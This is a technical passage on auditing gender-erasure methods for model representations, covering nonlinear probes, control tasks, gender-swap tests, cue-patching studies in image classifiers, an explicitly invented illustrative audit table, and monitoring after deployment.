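The probes must be new because, as Elazar and Goldberg found, a fresh classifier can recover an attribute that the training adversary no longer detects. Balancing the sample prevents a probe from predicting gender from profession alone, a problem Kumar and colleagues described. A successful probe may still be using another correlated feature, such as a medical specialism. This is leakage if the aim is privacy, but using the specialism may be justified if the aim is fairness.

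If a linear probe is no more accurate on new data than always guessing the majority class, the eraser's linear guarantee probably holds for those data. If a neural probe also fails, the vectors contain no gender pattern that this network could learn from this many examples, though a stronger network might still find one.

One probe in Avitan and colleagues' results was too weak to detect the gender information that remained. After LEACE, a new neural probe predicted gender from Gemma-3-12B's vectors with 53.9% accuracy, exactly the majority-class rate. They then deleted a few more directions from the same vectors, and another new probe reached 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information, so the first probe must have missed some. The difference of almost 7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set had 2,400 biographies.

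A developer should therefore try several kinds of probe and report the result of the most accurate one. The developer also needs a test set large enough to distinguish slight leakage from none. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2 points with 2,400 examples and 6 points with 300.

### The word vectors that still clustered by gender

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed the problem with measuring success only by the quantity removed. It examined the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains new word vectors with gender concentrated in one coordinate, which users can then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias when it was defined as a word vector's component along the direction from "she" to "he", the definition they used.

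Gonen and Goldberg instead looked at how the words related to each other. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original vectors and used a clustering algorithm to split those words' edited vectors into two groups. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | 2016 method, before | 2016 method, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
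|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

The edits changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most of its other similarities intact. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correlation between a profession word's original bias and its number of male-associated neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 with the 2016 method, and from 0.82 to 0.79 with GN-GloVe.

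The clustering and classification tests used the most strongly gendered words, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg didn't train a hiring classifier on the edited vectors, so they showed only that such a classifier could learn to favour male-associated words on a résumé.

### Checking for damage

An eraser can make every probe fail by destroying the vectors, so probe results need to be reported with results on control tasks. Avitan and colleagues used two sets of controls for celebrity photos, which help identify the kind of damage. The controls least correlated with "Male" include narrow eyes, pale skin and whether the photo is blurry.

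If the edit lowered accuracy on blurriness, that would mean it damages information unrelated to gender. A drop only on closely correlated controls, such as wearing lipstick, would suggest that it removes whatever accompanies gender. Unchanged accuracy on both kinds of control is evidence only about the properties tested, since nobody can list everything a vector encodes.

With LEACE, refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised both profession accuracy and the gap between men and women, so the developer should measure each before and after refitting.

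### Swapping the attribute in real inputs

A developer can test whether the classifier uses gender by changing "she" to "he" throughout a biography, running the whole model again and comparing the predictions. This is more direct than using a probe, which can't establish whether the classifier does. The developer should record changes in probability as well as in label, because a drop from 95% to 55% for "surgeon" may not change the label.

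Any edit changes some predictions, so replacing the person's name with another name of the same gender gives a useful baseline. If this changes 3% of predictions and a gender swap changes 4%, gender has little effect.

Passing the test shows that the prediction doesn't depend on the swapped words, but other cues may still affect it. A faulty swap may also cause a failure, so the developer should inspect the cases where the prediction changed.

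### Image classifiers that keep the effect of a cue

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used swapped images to study how a misleading cue affects a classifier from layer to layer. One of their main datasets, Waterbirds, pastes photos of birds onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The other, UrbanCars, has city and country cars, each with a background and a nearby object that match the type of car 95% of the time. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer as follows:

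1. Make a copy of the image with the cue changed. The same bird or car gets the opposite kind of background, or the nearby object disappears.
2. Run the original and the copy through the classifier and save the internal states at every layer.
3. At one layer, replace the original's states at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the remaining layers finish.
4. Calculate how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this removes. Repeat for each layer.

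Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 with a water background and 2 with a land background. If replacing the states at an early layer lowers the score from 5 to 2.3, it removes 90% of the background's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, it removes 10%.

In 86–93% of the image pairs, depending on the dataset and network, the share removed fell to 20% or less and stayed there for at least three layers. This typically began about 60% of the way through the network. By then, the background had influenced states elsewhere in the image, so replacing the states at its original location removed little of its effect.

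The paper's subtitle is "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", but the classifier had seen the cue, which was removed only inside the network, at one location and one layer at a time. Editing a larger area delayed the loss of control but didn't prevent it. As a check, Wang and Lu also used copies with a different background of the same kind, such as another stretch of water, and these did not reproduce the pattern. The percentages cover only images in which the cue clearly affected the score, about half of the usable pairs.

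Wang and Lu then compared several edits with the classifier's weights fixed. The table gives the accuracy (chance is 50%) of a linear probe for the cue near the end of the network. The residual is the distance between the edited prediction and the prediction for the copy, divided by that distance before the edit. It is 0 if the two predictions match and 1 if the edit brings them no closer.

| Edit | Probe's accuracy on the cue | Residual | Worst-group accuracy |
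|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 | 61.8% |
| INLP at the cue's location | 51.8% | 0.31 | 81.8% |
| LEACE at the cue's location | 50.9% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| LEACE at every location | 50.4% | 0.27 | 82.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 | 85.6% |

Wang and Lu's own method, Evidence Reset, uses one small network to choose which layer to edit for each image and another to estimate what the states at the cue's location would have been without the cue. The method needs a map of that location for every new image. The probe detected slightly more of the cue after Evidence Reset than after LEACE. A developer who ranked the methods by the probe alone would therefore choose LEACE, even though Evidence Reset had the lower residual and the higher worst-group accuracy.

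The residual of 0.28 is weaker evidence of continued reliance than it seems, because the copies used for background cues contain the opposite background. Suppose the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% over water and 50% over land. An edited classifier that ignored the background might give 70% for both, but its residual would still be 0.21. Evidence Reset has an advantage on this measure because Wang and Lu trained it to match the predictions for the copies. Its 3-point lead over LEACE in worst-group accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the copies.

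A linear probe's accuracy doesn't establish whether a classifier relies on an attribute. The probe can fail even though later layers use a nonlinear trace of the cue, or traces that have spread to other locations. Wang and Lu didn't train a nonlinear probe in this comparison, so their result doesn't show that a classifier can use a cue that is completely absent from its states. A classifier can also ignore gender even when a vector clearly encodes it.

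Correcting for one cue can also make a model rely more on another. In UrbanCars, correcting only for the background reduced the background's residual to 0.16 but raised the nearby object's residual from 1.00 to 1.05. The same correction raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and correcting for both cues, one after the other, raised it to 80.1%. An audit of a gender edit should therefore check whether the model now relies more on race or age.

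### Groups and changed correlations

High worst-group accuracy and small true-positive-rate gaps rule out large differences in accuracy between men and women, but individual predictions may still depend on gender. Small groups make these measures uncertain. If a classifier recognises 60% of 50 female surgeons, the margin of error is about 14 points. With 28 professions and two genders, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of 56 accuracies, so it may also be low partly by chance.

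The kind of error a model makes helps to identify the cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a test for robot-control models trained on data where each task usually appears with a particular irrelevant visual cue. The test reverses the pairing and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in its instructions. For biographies, the equivalent test counts how many female surgeons the classifier labels as nurses. Errors spread evenly over unrelated professions would point to general inaccuracy rather than reliance on gender.

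Changing the mix of groups in the test data shows what would happen if the correlation changed. The unedited classifier in the earlier invented example is right for 96% of male surgeons and female nurses, and for 62% of female surgeons and male nurses. If a share r of people fit the pattern, its accuracy is:

accuracy = 96% × r + 62% × (1 − r)

This gives 92.6% when r is 0.9 and 65.4% when r is 0.1. The calculation assumes that only the mix changes, but applicants in another country may also write different biographies, and testing that requires new data.

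To test the removal method as well as one model, the developer has to retrain at several strengths of correlation between the attribute and the label, because a method that passes at a weak correlation may have had little reliance to remove. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that image classifiers relied mostly on the object when background or colour correlated weakly with the label, and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation rose. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the rate of an artificial shortcut from 0% to 100% and found the same trend.

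The hardest case is a perfect correlation between the attribute and the label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a bird dataset in which every training label fits both the bird and its background, so the labels don't determine which one the model should use. Test data with the same correlation can't show whether the model relies on the background. The developer needs some examples in which the bird and background don't match, even if someone has to make them.

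### An illustrative audit

The figures below are invented. Three methods edit the same classifier, which labels people as surgeons or nurses. The probe results come from a sample balanced by gender, so guessing gender at random is right 50% of the time. On the control task, always guessing the most common answer is right 60% of the time.

| Test | No edit | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
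| Linear probe for gender | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Neural probe for gender | 98% | 79% | 51% | 50% |
| Control task accuracy | 85% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| Predictions changed by a gender swap | 22% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| Predictions changed by a new name of the same gender | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% | 86% | 0% |
| Root-mean-square gap | 34 points | 11 points | 0 points | 0 points |
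| Accuracy when 90% of people fit the pattern | 92.6% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy when 10% of people fit the pattern | 65.4% | 82.1% | 86.0% | 50.0% |

Method A behaves like a linear eraser. The linear probe fails to predict gender, but the neural probe predicts it 29 points above chance, so gender remains in a nonlinear form. The classifier still uses some of it. Gender swaps change 9% of predictions, compared with 2% for the harmless name change, and accuracy drops by almost 9 points when the correlation reverses.

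Method B has the best group results of the three, and neither probe detects gender. But swapping the gender words changes one prediction in five. Of 100 female surgeons, the classifier recognises 86. After the swap, 10 of those 86 lose the correct label and 10 of the other 14 gain it, so the total is still 86. As in the XOR example, the effects on individuals cancel out in the group averages. The developer should read some of the changed cases to make sure that the swaps altered only gender.

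Method C passes every test for gender because it predicts "surgeon" for every input, so a report that listed only leakage, changed predictions and gaps would rank it first. Its overall accuracy is 50% regardless of the correlation, its control accuracy equals the majority-class rate, and its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every nurse.

### Monitoring after deployment

These results describe one version of the model on one set of data. A fitted eraser equalises the groups' averages in the sample used to fit it, but a difference can return when new kinds of people apply. The developer can monitor for this without gender labels by comparing the average vector and the rate of each prediction with their values at the audit. A shift in either is a reason to test again. But gender differences can grow while both stay the same, so stable values don't prove the edit still works.

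Swap tests can run regularly because the gendered words to change are in the text itself. If swaps normally change 3% of predictions, chance variation will usually put the result of a weekly test of 1,000 biographies between 2% and 4%. Several weeks above that range would justify a full audit.

Testing with probes or group gaps requires a new labelled sample of recent inputs. If the classifier recognises about 70% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, the developer needs roughly 175 of each to measure the gap to within 10 points. European Union rules on deleting sensitive data may mean the developer has to collect labels such as race again for each audit.

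After fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure, because the eraser now receives different vectors. If the direction between men's and women's average vectors rotates by 30 degrees, an eraser that deletes only the old direction leaves half of the difference between the averages. An old probe may then fail to detect gender only because this direction has changed, so the developer has to train new probes. An encoder trained for invariance can also relearn gender if the fine-tuning omits the invariance penalty.

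A company that uses a model through a paid service may not control when the model changes. It can keep a fixed set of original and swapped résumés and test each new version on them before using it for decisions. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.
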